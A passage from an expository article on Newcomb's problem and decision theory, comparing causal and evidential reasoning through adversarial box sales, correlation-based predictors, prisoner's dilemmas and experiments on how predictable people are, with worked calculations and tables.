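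Neal objects that Nozick punishes coin-tossers arbitrarily. In Nozick's 1969 paper, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone he expects to choose at random, which Neal compares to a rule against using logarithms while deliberating. Spencer and Wells impose a similar penalty in the Frustrater's game. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a decision to consult a coin should be as predictable as any other decision, even if the result of the toss is not. Their seller also has a commercial motive for penalising coin-tossers, who cost her money, unlike people who think about logarithms.

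### Choices that undermine themselves

Some causal decision theorists think that, in cases like these, the theory should also require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best by CDT once the chooser knows they will make it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because it looks $1,000 better than taking one whatever the chooser expects to do.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no option passes in the Adversarial Offer. With the original sums, a buyer who knows he will buy one box expects to lose 25 cents on it, but would expect to gain at least $1.25 by buying the other. If he knows he will decline, he would expect to gain at least $1.25 by buying either box.

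Tossing an unpredictable fair coin to choose a box is ratifiable, because once the buyer knows he will toss it, both boxes are equally likely to hold money and he has no reason to prefer either. Requiring ratifiability can therefore make him toss the coin when ordinary CDT would not. Changing the odds can also offset the extra cent in B1. If the seller predicts by running a simulation of the buyer that tosses its own coin with the same odds, he is indifferent between the boxes when he buys B1 about 50.2% of the time, because the slightly greater chance that she predicted B1 cancels the extra cent. But tossing the coin is no longer ratifiable if she leaves both boxes empty for people she expects to toss, because a buyer who knows he will toss would rather not buy. Not buying isn't ratifiable either, because once he knows he won't buy, he would rather have a box.

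Other philosophers have described how someone might reason his way to a balanced state of mind. Lu presents a version drawn from Frank Arntzenius and James M. Joyce, who trace the idea to Brian Skyrms. The person starts with some probability of choosing each option, works out what each is worth given those probabilities, and becomes somewhat more inclined to choose whichever looks best. This changes what he believes about the prediction, so he recalculates until the probabilities stop changing.

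In the Adversarial Offer, let q be the buyer's probability that he will end up with B1, and suppose he has ruled out declining and thinks the seller errs only by predicting the wrong box. If her accuracy is a, the probability that B1 holds money is

a − (2a − 1)q

If the seller's accuracy is 0.75 and the prize is $3, a buyer who is 80% sure that he will buy B1 expects to gain 5 cents from it and 95 cents from B2, so he shifts towards B2. When he is 60% sure of B1, the figures are 35 cents and 65 cents, so he shifts further. At 50% he expects to gain 50 cents from either box, and he stops. The seller's accuracy affects how fast the expected gains change as he shifts, but both are 50 cents when he stops, whether she is right 51% or 99% of the time.

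Philosophers disagree about what the buyer should do next, and the seller's profit depends on the answer. By Lu's account, Harper holds that only the even mixture is permissible, so the buyer must choose each box with probability one half. If he succeeds, the seller's accuracy is one half. Joyce allows him to pick either box by any arbitrary tie-breaker, even one the seller can predict perfectly, in which case he loses his whole dollar every time. Arntzenius and David Wallace have also defended mixed decisions. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of the relevant cases their proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility. He tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal, which lets a seller who can predict the tie-breaker exploit the buyer.

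### Randomizing in one's head

The buyer may not need a coin to be unpredictable. Neal observes that a person could decide by whether the digits of her phone number add up to an even number, which she probably won't know until she adds them. He thinks a chooser who keeps wavering over Newcomb insurance also randomizes mentally, though unintentionally, so forbidding randomizing in such a problem amounts to forbidding the use of CDT.

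Neal leaves open whether this argument covers the Adversarial Offer, but much of it seems to carry over. If a buyer wavered between the boxes until some unforeseeable moment, he couldn't consistently keep believing that the seller was right 75% of the time. If his final choice is independent of her prediction, she can reach 75% only if he favors one box by at least three to one. But then she has probably predicted that box, so the other one looks better to him.

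However, the argument applies only to buyers who keep switching until an unpredictable moment, and nothing in ordinary CDT requires this. A buyer can stop when the boxes look equally good and take the one on the left. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the reply that someone so predictable isn't following CDT, and find it unsatisfactory because it would mean that a deterministic computer program could never follow CDT if the seller knew its code. The seller also doesn't need many predictable buyers. If 80% of buyers end up choosing at random with equal probability, and she predicts the choices of the other 20% with an accuracy of 0.9, she makes nearly eight cents a sale on average with a $2.20 prize.

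Even real randomness protects the buyer only if it is independent of whatever the seller uses to predict him. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a variant in which the seller simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the simulated buyer doesn't take. If the simulated buyer takes neither, the seller fills one of the boxes at random. When the real and simulated buyers can randomize independently, the best policy to adopt in advance is to pick a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average. When they can't, such as when both use the same random number, the best policy is to buy nothing, because they would always choose the same box and the real buyer would find it empty. If the two choices match with probability m, the buyer's average gain is 3(1 − m) − 1 dollars, so he loses money on average when they match more than two thirds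 of the time, even if each choice is random by itself.

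## What a predictor that is only correlated with the choice can extract

A predictor can use any observable trait that correlates with people's choices, such as their age or where they live, even if he doesn't understand how they choose. How much he can extract from the correlation depends on his edge, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that edge.

Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first saw no mystery in a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Stalnaker assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so the predictor could predict this for everybody and usually be right. He later acknowledged that he had been wrong about how people choose. If 95% of people did take both boxes, a predictor who always predicted "both boxes" would be 95% accurate. But his edge would be zero because his prediction never varied, and EDT, like CDT, would recommend taking both boxes.

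Neal tests intuitions about unequal hit rates with a predictor whose rates are 0.2 for one-boxers and 0.9 for two-boxers, which gives an edge of 0.1. If nine people in ten take one box, the predictor is right only 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9), yet one-boxers average almost twice as much as two-boxers. Reversing every prediction would raise the predictor's accuracy to 73%, but two-boxers would then average more than one-boxers.

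| Predictor | Share who take one box | Overall accuracy | Edge | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts both boxes | 5% | 95% | 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Hit rates of 0.2 and 0.9 | 90% | 27% | 0.1 | $200,000 | $101,000 |
| The same predictions, reversed | 90% | 73% | −0.1 | $800,000 | $901,000 |

Neal wonders whether people who accept EDT would take one box against the 27% predictor. They would have to leave $1,000 in plain view while believing the opaque box was 80% likely to be empty. He supposes some would, because taking one box doubles their chance of $1 million from 10% to 20%.

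### Edge and the correlation coefficient

Statisticians usually measure the strength of an association with a correlation coefficient. Let b be the share of people who take one box and s the share for whom the predictor predicts it. Counting one box as 1 and both boxes as 0, the correlation between choices and predictions is

edge × √[b(1 − b) / (s(1 − s))]

The two measures are equal when the predictor predicts one-boxing as often as people do it. Otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose both hit rates are 0.9, but only 1% of people take one box. The predictor then predicts one-boxing for 10.8% of people, most of whom take both boxes, and the correlation is only 0.26. If half the population took one box, the correlation would be 0.8. In both populations, the edge is 0.8 and one-boxers average $900,000. A correlation that looks weak may therefore be worth a lot of money to people who make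 the rarer choice.

### Predicting from categories

Neal describes how someone could build a predictor from such correlations. The predictor sorts people into groups using facts that can be checked, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Those four facts give 16 groups. The facts need not influence the choice. Height might help predict it only because height is related to sex, which might in turn be related to how people choose.

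For each group, let w be its share of the population, q the share of its members who take one box, and p the probability with which the predictor predicts one box for a member. Adding over all the groups, his hit rates are

one-boxers: sum of pqw / sum of qw

two-boxers: sum of (1 − p)(1 − q)w / sum of (1 − q)w

In Neal's main example there are two groups. The larger contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. The smaller contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. As percentages of the whole population:

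| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 4% | 76% | 80% |
| Smaller group | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| Everyone | 15% | 85% | 100% |

The obvious rule is to predict whatever most members of a person's group do. This correctly predicts 11 of every 15 one-boxers and 76 of every 85 two-boxers, so the hit rates are 0.733 and 0.894. To make them equal, the predictor has to randomise, predicting one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group. Both hit rates are then 0.770, the highest equal rates these groups allow.

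| Rule | Hit rate, one-boxers | Hit rate, two-boxers | Overall accuracy | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict both boxes | 0 | 1 | 85% | 0 |
| Predict the group's majority choice | 0.733 | 0.894 | 87% | 0.63 |
| Randomise to equalise the hit rates | 0.770 | 0.770 | 77% | 0.54 |

Knowing people's groups raises the best overall accuracy by only two percentage points, from 85% to 87%, but it raises the edge from zero to 0.63. Neal then equalises the hit rates so that a single figure describes the predictor, as in the usual statement of Newcomb's problem. This lowers both the accuracy and the edge.

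A predictor who wanted the largest possible edge would follow neither rule. Rearranging the formulas shows that the edge is

sum of pw(q − b) / (b(1 − b))

so he should predict one box for every group in which one-boxing is more common than in the population as a whole, even if most of the group takes both. Neal has another example in which 40% of a small group take one box, nobody else does, and the group makes up a tenth of the population. Predicting one box for the whole group makes the predictor right 94% of the time, whereas he would be right 96% of the time if he always predicted both boxes. But every one-boxer now gets the million, and two-boxers average $63,500. The edge is 0.94, although 60% of the people he expects to take one box take both.

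To use any of these rules, the predictor must know how each group chooses. He can't rely on asking people, since what they say about a hypothetical game may differ from what they would do in a real one. Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor who tells a sample of people that his predictions have proven, say, 70% accurate, bribes witnesses to vouch for this, and records what the people choose. If the results would let him reach 70%, the claim has become true and he can start playing for real. If not, he tries a lower figure on new people. Neal concedes that every figure above 50.05% might fail, though he thinks this unlikely.

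Combining 20 yes-or-no facts produces more than a million groups, too many to sample one by one. A statistical model that considers the facts and the choice only in pairs has 231 parameters. The predictor could use the model's estimates to form a few larger groups, then check how the members of each group choose.

The group figures in these examples are invented, and Neal is confident that real groups differ enough because of the common observation that groups differ in nearly everything. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did find a rule that would have predicted about 70% of their subjects' choices. Very small differences are enough for Newcomb's problem with the usual sums. If two groups are the same size and half of all people take one box, the predictor's edge is the difference between the groups' one-boxing rates. An edge of 0.001 requires rates of 50.05% and 49.95%. It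 would be surprising if no observable trait divided people into groups that differed by at least that much.

### When the chooser knows what the predictor knows

The hit rates describe people in general, but a chooser who knows her own group and the predictor's rule can work out the chance that her box is full without considering her choice. In the two-group example with equal hit rates, a member of the smaller group knows that her box is full, while a member of the larger group knows that it is full with probability 0.139, whether she takes one box or two. Under EDT, one box is then worth about $139,000 to the member of the larger group and both boxes about $140,000, so she takes both.

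Her group *screens off* her choice from the prediction, meaning that once she knows her group, her choice gives her no further information about what he predicted. The philosophy student in the story by Viger, Hefer and Viger was in this position.

If she knows the rule but not her group, perhaps because the groups differ in a gene she has never had tested, her choice is again evidence about whether the box is full. Among people who take one box, 73% belong to the smaller group, and their boxes are always full. The other 27% belong to the larger group, and 13.9% of their boxes are full. Together these give the 0.770 probability that a one-boxer's box is full. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box and expects $770,000.

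She would not want to be told which group she is in. She would take both boxes whatever she heard, and before hearing it she would expect the opaque box to be full with a probability of only about 0.31 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.139). The game would then be worth about $312,000 to her, so she would pay up to $458,000 not to be told, even though telling her could not remove money from the box. A causal decision theorist would pay nothing to hear the information or to avoid it, since she takes both boxes regardless.

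Real choosers will usually know something in between. Neal calculates what a chooser should believe if she knows her group and its size but not how its members tend to choose. Her own choice is then evidence about what people like her do. He assumes two groups, a predictor who is right 70% of the time for both choices, and a chooser who initially considers all one-boxing rates equally likely. If the groups are the same size, she should still think the predictor has a 0.7 probability of being right about her. If one group makes up 80% of the population and the other 20%, the probability is 0.717 for a member of the larger group and 0.631 for a member of the smaller one.

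The chooser also knows things about herself that the predictor doesn't. In one of Neal's calculations, she has a trait that only a fifth of people share and that the predictor never asks about, and she should think he has a 0.56 probability of being right about her. That is still more than high enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. In the most lopsided case Neal tabulates, she has strong prior opinions about both groups, and her probability of a correct prediction is 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.287 if she takes both. Neal says this doesn't meet the conditions of Newcomb's problem, since neither figure is 0.7. But the two figures still add up to 1.056, so under EDT the expected payoff is about $55,000 higher for one-boxing.

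### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theorists use screening off to answer a well-known objection. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Susan would enjoy smoking, and nearly everyone thinks she should smoke. On a simple EDT calculation, however, she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. According to the tickle defence, the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. Susan can feel whether she has this desire, or "tickle", and once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT also recommends smoking.

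A predictor who relies on people's desires or first inclinations has the same difficulty. If a chooser notices that she leans towards two boxes, and knows that the predictor uses such leanings, she already knows that the opaque box is probably empty. The defence doesn't help if the prediction depends on something she can't observe in herself, or on how she will reason from desires and beliefs that everyone shares.

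Philosophers disagree about whether a common cause could work through people's reasoning in this way. Ellery Eells argued that it couldn't among rational people, because they would all use the same correct decision rule. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of it, and they would need no special decision rule to smoke. Neal answers Ahmed with a story in which everyone wants to smoke and knows about the lesion, so only their decision rules can differ. He admits that the story is implausible, though not much more so than the usual one. His answer to Eells is better. Careful people have disagreed about decision rules for decades in the debate on Newcomb's problem, so at least some of them are making a mistake.

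Neal also suspects that people approve of Susan's smoking because they reason causally, and that the tickle defence is an attempt to justify that judgment afterwards. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a related fix, in which an evidential decision theorist can reconsider after learning what she would otherwise have done. It cites versions by Richard Jeffrey, Eells and Huw Price, and judges such attempts largely unsuccessful so far.

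### Selling boxes to two groups

How much a box seller can make from a correlation depends on the same facts. Suppose half her customers live in the north of a town and half in the south. Northerners buy B1 60% of the time and southerners buy B2 60% of the time, perhaps out of habit when the boxes look equally good. The boxes sell equally well across the town, so a seller who knew only the totals could do no better than guess. If she knows which half a customer lives in, she can predict that he will buy the more popular box there, and she will be right 60% of the time. She then puts the prize in the other box.

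Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's conditions, a seller with this accuracy makes an average of 16 cents on a $1 box if the prize is $2.10, and nearly 20 cents if the prize is barely above $2.

The seller can do this only while her rule is secret. A northerner who learns it knows that B2 holds the prize and will buy it whether he follows EDT or CDT. If the prize is $2.10, she loses $1.10 to him.

| What the buyer knows | Under CDT | Under EDT | Causal buyer's average result, $2.10 prize |
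|---|---|---|---|
| Only that she is right 60% of the time | Buys a box | Declines | −$0.16 |
| Her rule, but not his own group | Buys a box | Declines | −$0.16 |
| Her rule and his own group | Buys the full box | Buys the full box | +$1.10 |

(The middle row needs groups that people can't identify themselves, so a gene would work better than an address.)

Adding randomness to a published rule would not stop the seller from losing money. A buyer who knows her probabilities and his own group knows the true chance that each box is full, and his choice doesn't change either chance. Since she always fills at least one box, the one more likely to be full is full at least half the time. If the prize is more than twice the price, the condition that guaranteed her a sale, that box is worth more on average than he pays, so she loses money on average.

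The seller can afford only a few customers who know her rule. If she predicts the others correctly 60% of the time, she breaks even at a prize of $2.10 when about 13% of customers know the rule, and no prize that guarantees a sale lets her break even when more than one in six do. Customers who toss coins cost her much less, only five cents each on average at a prize of $2.10. She still makes money at that prize when three quarters of her customers toss coins and she predicts the rest correctly 60% of the time.

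The secret would also be hard to keep. Every northerner who buys B1 finds it empty and every northerner who buys B2 finds the prize, so a few neighbors who compared results could discover the pattern. The seller could weaken the pattern by predicting the less popular box a quarter of the time, but that would lower her accuracy to 55% and the most she could make to ten cents per dollar. Northerners would still find B1 empty three times in four.

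A seller can profit even if her predictions are uncorrelated with her customers' choices, as long as the customers don't know which box most of them buy. Suppose 95% of buyers choose B1, and she always predicts B1 and puts $2.10 in B2. Her prediction never varies, so it can't be correlated with anyone's choice. For every thousand buyers, she makes $950 from the 950 who buy B1 and loses $55 to the 50 who buy B2, an average profit of 89.5 cents per sale. But this works only if each buyer thinks B1 is at least about as likely as B2 to be full. If they learned that B1 was the usual choice, and that she relied on this, they would all buy B2.

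### What the buyer's beliefs have to leave out

Let m be the probability a buyer gives to a box being full before he counts his choice as evidence, and n the share of purchased boxes that really are full. He buys only when m is above the payoff ratio and the seller profits only when n is below it, so both can happen only if m is greater than n. With a prize v, the gain he expects and the profit she makes always add up to

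(m − n)v

For northerners who don't know the rule, m is 0.5 and n is 0.4. With a $2.10 prize, the difference of 0.1 is worth 21 cents, the sum of the five cents the buyer expects to gain and the 16 cents the seller actually makes.

Someone with mistaken beliefs can lose money under any decision theory. But if a causal buyer's beliefs are accurate but incomplete, m can exceed n only if his choice carries information about the box that those beliefs lacked. This is why telling him the rule and his group protects him completely, but telling him the seller's accuracy doesn't protect him, because CDT gives him no way to use it.

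*Dutch-Booking CDT* argues that a bookmaker can exploit such gaps more generally. When a causal decision theorist's causal and evidential expectations differ in some decision, he can offer her a bet on the outcome as part of the same act, and she will value it using her causal expectation. Immediately afterwards, before she has observed anything else, he offers her another bet, which she values using her evidential expectation. The paper is a short note that doesn't try to establish exactly which decisions the argument covers, but it is consistent with the arithmetic here, since the bookmaker can exploit her only if the two expectations differ.

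A causal decision theorist who loses money to a predictor that is only correlated with the choice wouldn't necessarily gain by adopting EDT, at least in Newcomb's problem. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one decision theory, and asks which theory would leave people richest. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, teaching people EDT won't change his predictions, so everyone who switches to one box loses $1,000, however large his edge was beforehand. If he can also detect effects of the theory itself, for example in people's eye movements, switching may be worthwhile. Let D be the amount by which adopting CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that he predicts two boxes. By Sjölander's calculation, CDT leaves people richer when D is below the payoff ratio. The threshold is again 0.001, but here it applies to how much adopting a theory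 changes the prediction, rather than to how strongly the choice indicates the prediction.

In the box sale, lessons in EDT would help buyers even if they didn't change the seller's predictions, because buyers would decline and save the 16 cents they now lose on average. They would do better still if everyone in the town bought B1 while the seller kept to her old rule. The southerners would then all find the prize and the northerners would all find nothing, for an average gain of five cents. The seller's profit depends on northerners and southerners settling ties differently.

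### Another prisoner as the predictor

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem without a predictor. Two prisoners in separate rooms can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets $1 million if the other leaves the $1,000. Neither can influence the other, so each faces the four payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. Nobody has to predict anything, as long as some process that *could* serve as a prediction determines who gets the million.

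For Lewis, the obvious way to predict a choice is to make a replica of the chooser and see what it does. An atom-by-atom copy would be very reliable, and a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus might be too. Another person in the same predicament is a poor replica but may be good enough. Two prisoners may choose alike because both are rational or because both are irrational in the same way. Lewis thought Newcomb problems were not just fantasies, since prisoner's dilemmas are examples of them and are "deplorably common in real life".

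The tickle defence can be raised here too. If a shared mechanism makes both prisoners want the thousand, a prisoner who notices her own desire learns nothing more about her partner from her choice. Ahmed replied, in a passage Neal quotes, that the prisoners may instead share a chancy way of deliberating. A prisoner then can't know what she will choose until she has decided, so her decision is still evidence about her partner's.

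Neal accepts that EDT and CDT disagree in this case, but doubts that another prisoner is much like Newcomb's predictor. A fellow prisoner's choice is no more a prediction about one particular prisoner than about anyone else of the same type. If prisoners from a single population are paired at random, those who leave the thousand (cooperate) average $1,000 less than those who take it (defect). Cooperators do better only if people are paired within groups that behave differently. For example, if 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group cooperate, and pairs are drawn within each group, a cooperator's partner cooperates 68% of the time and a defector's partner 32%, so cooperators average $680,000 and defectors $321,000. If pairs are drawn from both groups combined, cooperators average $500,000 and defectors $501,000.

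A prisoner who doesn't know how common cooperation is can still treat her own choice as evidence about it, even if pairs form at random. Neal calculates how strong that evidence is. Suppose her opinion about the share of cooperators is roughly what she would have after seeing n people in this situation, half of whom cooperated. If she cooperates, she in effect observes one more cooperator, and the probability that her partner cooperates becomes (n/2 + 1)/(n + 1). If she defects, it becomes (n/2)/(n + 1). The difference between these probabilities is her edge:

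1/(n + 1)

With the usual sums, EDT recommends cooperating if this exceeds 0.001, which Neal puts at fewer than 1,000 observed cases. The cases don't have to be evenly divided, because the edge is the same whatever share of the n people cooperated. What matters is how many she has seen:

| Cases observed | Edge | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | Cooperate |
| 10 | 0.091 | Cooperate |
| 100 | 0.0099 | Cooperate |
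| 998 | 0.001001 | Cooperate |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | Defect |

Someone who initially thinks every rate of cooperation is equally likely reasons as if she had already seen two cases. As she observes more people, she learns less from her own choice about the next person's, and she would learn nothing about it if she knew the exact rate. This assumes she considers herself and her partner typical of the people she has observed.

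In general, EDT recommends cooperating when n is below L/S − 1, so the limit depends heavily on the payoffs. If cooperating gave the other prisoner $10,000 instead of a million, EDT would recommend it only if she had seen fewer than nine cases, and if it gave him $2,000, only if she had seen none.

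## How predictable people have proved in experiments

Neal's groups are invented, but psychologists have run versions of Newcomb's problem, and engineers have measured how often a program can guess a person's next move in a simple game. The games are better evidence of how predictable people are, because the two Newcomb experiments with the most detailed results used fake predictors.

### Shafir and Tversky's experiment

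For *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky had 40 people answer several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas for points. In the final question, which Neal reprints, participants read that a program recently developed at MIT had analyzed their earlier answers and predicted their next choice. They could take only box B, which held either 250 points or nothing, or take both box B and box A, which held 20 points. They also read that 92% of the people who took only box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. Twenty-six participants (65%) took only box B and 14 (35%) took both.

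The two percentages imply hit rates of 0.92 and 0.83 and an edge of 0.75. The payoff ratio is 20/250, so one-boxing earns more on average if the edge is above 0.08. If the two hit rates were equal, this would require an accuracy above 0.54. Based on the stated figures, an evidential decision theorist would expect 230 points from taking one box and 62.5 from taking both.

The 26 one-boxers may not have done this sum. Shafir and Tversky had also found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know the other player's move, but would defect if they knew it, whichever move it was. They suggested that such people act as if they could influence something already settled, without really believing they can, and called this quasi-magical thinking.

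The MIT program did not exist. Neal guesses that the experimenters always put 250 points in box B. If so, everyone who took both boxes got 270 points and everyone who took one got 250.

Shafir and Tversky did find afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers, or roughly 18 of the 26 and 10 of the 14. That is an edge of 0.41, about five times what these payoffs require. If the rule had filled the boxes, one-boxers would have averaged 175 points and two-boxers 92.5. (Always predicting one box would have been right 65% of the time, with an edge of zero.)

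As Neal notes, the rule's accuracy is probably overstated, because Shafir and Tversky chose and scored the rule on the same 40 people. Several dozen answers per person allow a great many simple rules, and some will fit by luck. A rule no better than a coin toss has about one chance in 120 of classifying at least 28 of 40 people correctly. Someone who tried 100 independent rules of this kind would have a better than even chance of finding one that did this well. Testing the rule on new people would remove the bias. The sample is also small, so even if they had chosen the rule in advance, the standard error of its edge would be about 0.15, and the true edge could easily be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7.

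Neal denies, for several reasons, that the participants faced a true Newcomb problem. The claimed hit rates were unequal, though he considers this minor. The claim was also a lie, so the participants' belief in it was not well founded. Only about a dollar was at stake, so they may have cared about something other than the money, and may not have thought the claim worth questioning. They probably spent little time on the choice, since the whole session took about 40 minutes. It is also unclear whether they had good reason to apply the program's stated record to themselves.

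Ahmed has a different objection. He suspects that participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, the tickle defence applies, and evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Neal agrees that this would follow but sees little reason to think the participants believed this about the program.

Participants' beliefs about causation also matter. If someone thinks her choice can affect the earlier prediction, even CDT may recommend taking one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* raises this worry about a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson, in which 17 of 19 people took one box. It also reports two new studies. Most participants one-boxed in the first, but most two-boxed in the second, and the paper suggests that the results differed because the second study did more to rule out backwards causation. If that is right, some one-boxers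 in earlier experiments misunderstood the problem, and their choices are not evidence that they reasoned as EDT recommends.

### An AI predictor with no stated accuracy

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants. In the studies that used real money, box A held $1, and box B held $3 if an AI system had supposedly predicted one-boxing. The payoff ratio is one third, so an evidential decision theorist would take one box only if the system's accuracy were above 0.667. Participants weren't told how accurate the system was.

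In the first study, 41% took one box when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, and 26% did when a random wheel determined what was in box B. In the second, 42% of people who had first chatted with the AI took one box, compared with 45% of people who hadn't and 15.3% of people with a random generator. Some people evidently give up the dollar even when nobody claims to have predicted their choice.

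In the second study, participants also estimated how often the AI would correctly predict their choice if they played 100 times. The average estimates were 62.1% without the chat and 62.9% with it. At an accuracy of 62%, one box is worth $1.86 and both boxes $2.14, so EDT recommends both. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, but one-boxers should have given higher ones if people take one box when they believe the accuracy is above the threshold.

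This isn't decisive, because many participants could have given estimates above 66.7% even though the average was 62%. Participants also estimated the AI's accuracy only for the choice they had made, while EDT's recommendation depends on the hit rates for both choices. Someone who thought the AI would recognize 62% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers would give it an edge of 0.42, which is enough to justify taking one box.

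The AI did not really predict anyone's choice. In the first study it always "predicted" one-boxing, so every one-boxer in the AI group got $3 and could have had $4. In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI predicted one box every time for half of them and both boxes every time for the other half. In the second group, people who took one box kept finding it empty, and by the last round only 30.6% still did so. Overall accuracy across the two groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI's edge within each group was zero throughout. Accuracy rose because participants adapted to the AI, though an observer who looked only at accuracy might have thought that the AI was learning about them.

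An experimenter could test whether people respond to the computed threshold by telling different groups different accuracies, some above it and some below, or by varying the payoffs. Neither experiment did this. Shafir and Tversky gave everyone the same figures, while Naito and Shirado kept the sums fixed and withheld the accuracy. One-boxing was more common in the earlier experiment, where the claimed edge was far above the payoff ratio, than in the later one, where the average estimate implies an edge slightly below it. EDT would predict a difference in that direction, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute it to the threshold. The results therefore don't establish whether Neal is right to expect people to take both boxes more often when they believe the predictor is less accurate.

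### Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A player who correctly predicts the opponent's choice can always win, so a program's share of wins roughly measures how accurately it predicts its opponent. The opponent is in much the same position as a buyer in the Adversarial Offer.

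People are bad at choosing at random, which makes them easier to predict. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) cites psychological studies in which people asked for random sequences produced biased ones. It also describes a coin-matching program that exploits such habits. The program tracks, for example, what a player usually chooses after two zeros, and it looks back no more than three choices.

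Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* that a machine described by D. W. Hagelbarger in 1956 won 5,218 of 9,795 plays. That is 53.3%, more than six standard errors above half.

Their own program estimates how many steps ahead its opponent is thinking. The simplest player assumes the opponent will repeat their last move. A player one level up assumes the opponent is thinking this way and chooses a move in response, and so on. After each round, the program revises its estimate of the person's level and of how winning or losing tends to change it. Thirty volunteers played 150 rounds each against the program, and it beat 27 of them. When it chose at random instead, its average winnings stayed close to zero.

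To beat nine opponents in ten over 150 rounds, the program needed only about a 55.5% chance of winning each round, assuming that chance was the same in every round and against every person. Its predictions may have been slightly more accurate than this, because it sometimes deliberately acted against them to hide its method.

Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 161 for every 100 it lost, or 61.7% of the rounds that weren't ties. In the earlier bet, the man's opponent paid $6 when he won and collected $5 when he lost, so she needed to win only 54.5% of the time to break even. With the program's record, she would make an average of about 79 cents per round, excluding ties.

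If a box seller could predict her buyers equally well, her results on a $1 box would be:

| Record | Accuracy | Largest prize before she loses | Average profit, $3 prize | Average profit, $2.10 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagelbarger's machine | 0.533 | $2.14 | −$0.40 | $0.02 |
| Tian and colleagues' program | about 0.555 | $2.25 | −$0.34 | $0.07 |
| Rock-paper-scissors program | 0.617 | $2.61 | −$0.15 | $0.20 |

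None of the three reaches the 2/3 accuracy a seller needs with the original $3 prize, let alone the 0.75 that Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate. All three would be profitable with a $2.10 prize. On this evidence, a seller can exploit real people only if she is free to lower the prize.

These records come from repeated play, however, and a seller who meets a buyer only once has no sequence of choices to study. *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (2019) explains that if a population plays heads and tails equally often, a predictor that knows only the population's averages can't do better than chance, but one that follows an individual might detect a pattern, such as a tendency to play three heads and then three tails. With strangers, a seller would have to rely on a habit that many of them share or on differences between groups.

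The online players also had little reason to concentrate, since visitors to a website may lose nothing by playing carelessly. People might be harder to predict when playing for money, though Oesterheld and Conitzer think most people are somewhat predictable even when others can exploit their predictability.

### How many trials a threshold demands

After n trials, the standard error of an observed accuracy near one half is about 0.5/√n. For a predictor's expected score to be two standard errors above chance, the number of trials must be

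n = 1/(accuracy − 0.5)²

| True accuracy | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 400 |
| 0.51 | 10,000 |
| 0.5005 | 4,000,000 |

Even then, the predictor has only about a 50% chance of scoring that well, because luck will put its score below the expected value about half the time. About four times as many trials would make success nearly certain. One of Tian and colleagues' 150-round matches can establish the program's accuracy only if it wins at least 58% of the rounds. Their 30 matches together contain 4,500 rounds, which is enough to detect much smaller advantages.

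A predictor can easily exceed Newcomb's threshold of 0.5005, but accuracy at that level is extremely hard to verify. Testing a predictor with exactly this accuracy over four million games with the usual sums would cost about $2 trillion in prizes.

When few people make one of the choices, more trials are necessary, because one of the two hit rates then rests on a small group. If a share b of people take one box, the number needed to tell an edge from zero is roughly

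1/(b(1 − b) × edge²)

In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 65% of participants took one box. At that rate, it would take about 690 people to detect an edge of 0.08, the break-even figure for the experiment's payoffs.

A box seller has the related problem of telling a profitable business from a lucky run. If her accuracy is a and the prize is v, the standard deviation of her profit on one sale is v√(a(1 − a)). With the original sums this is $1.30, more than five times her average profit of 25 cents. Her expected total is two standard errors above zero after

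(2 × 1.30/0.25)² ≈ 108 sales

assuming the sales are independent. At that point she has about a 2% chance of having lost money overall. The same calculation for the measured accuracies gives:

| Accuracy | Sales needed, $3 prize | Sales needed, $2.10 prize | Sales needed, $2.02 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.533 | Never profitable | 12,500 | 1,300 |
| 0.555 | Never profitable | 1,000 | 390 |
| 0.617 | Never profitable | 110 | 76 |
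| 0.75 | 108 | 15 | 13 |

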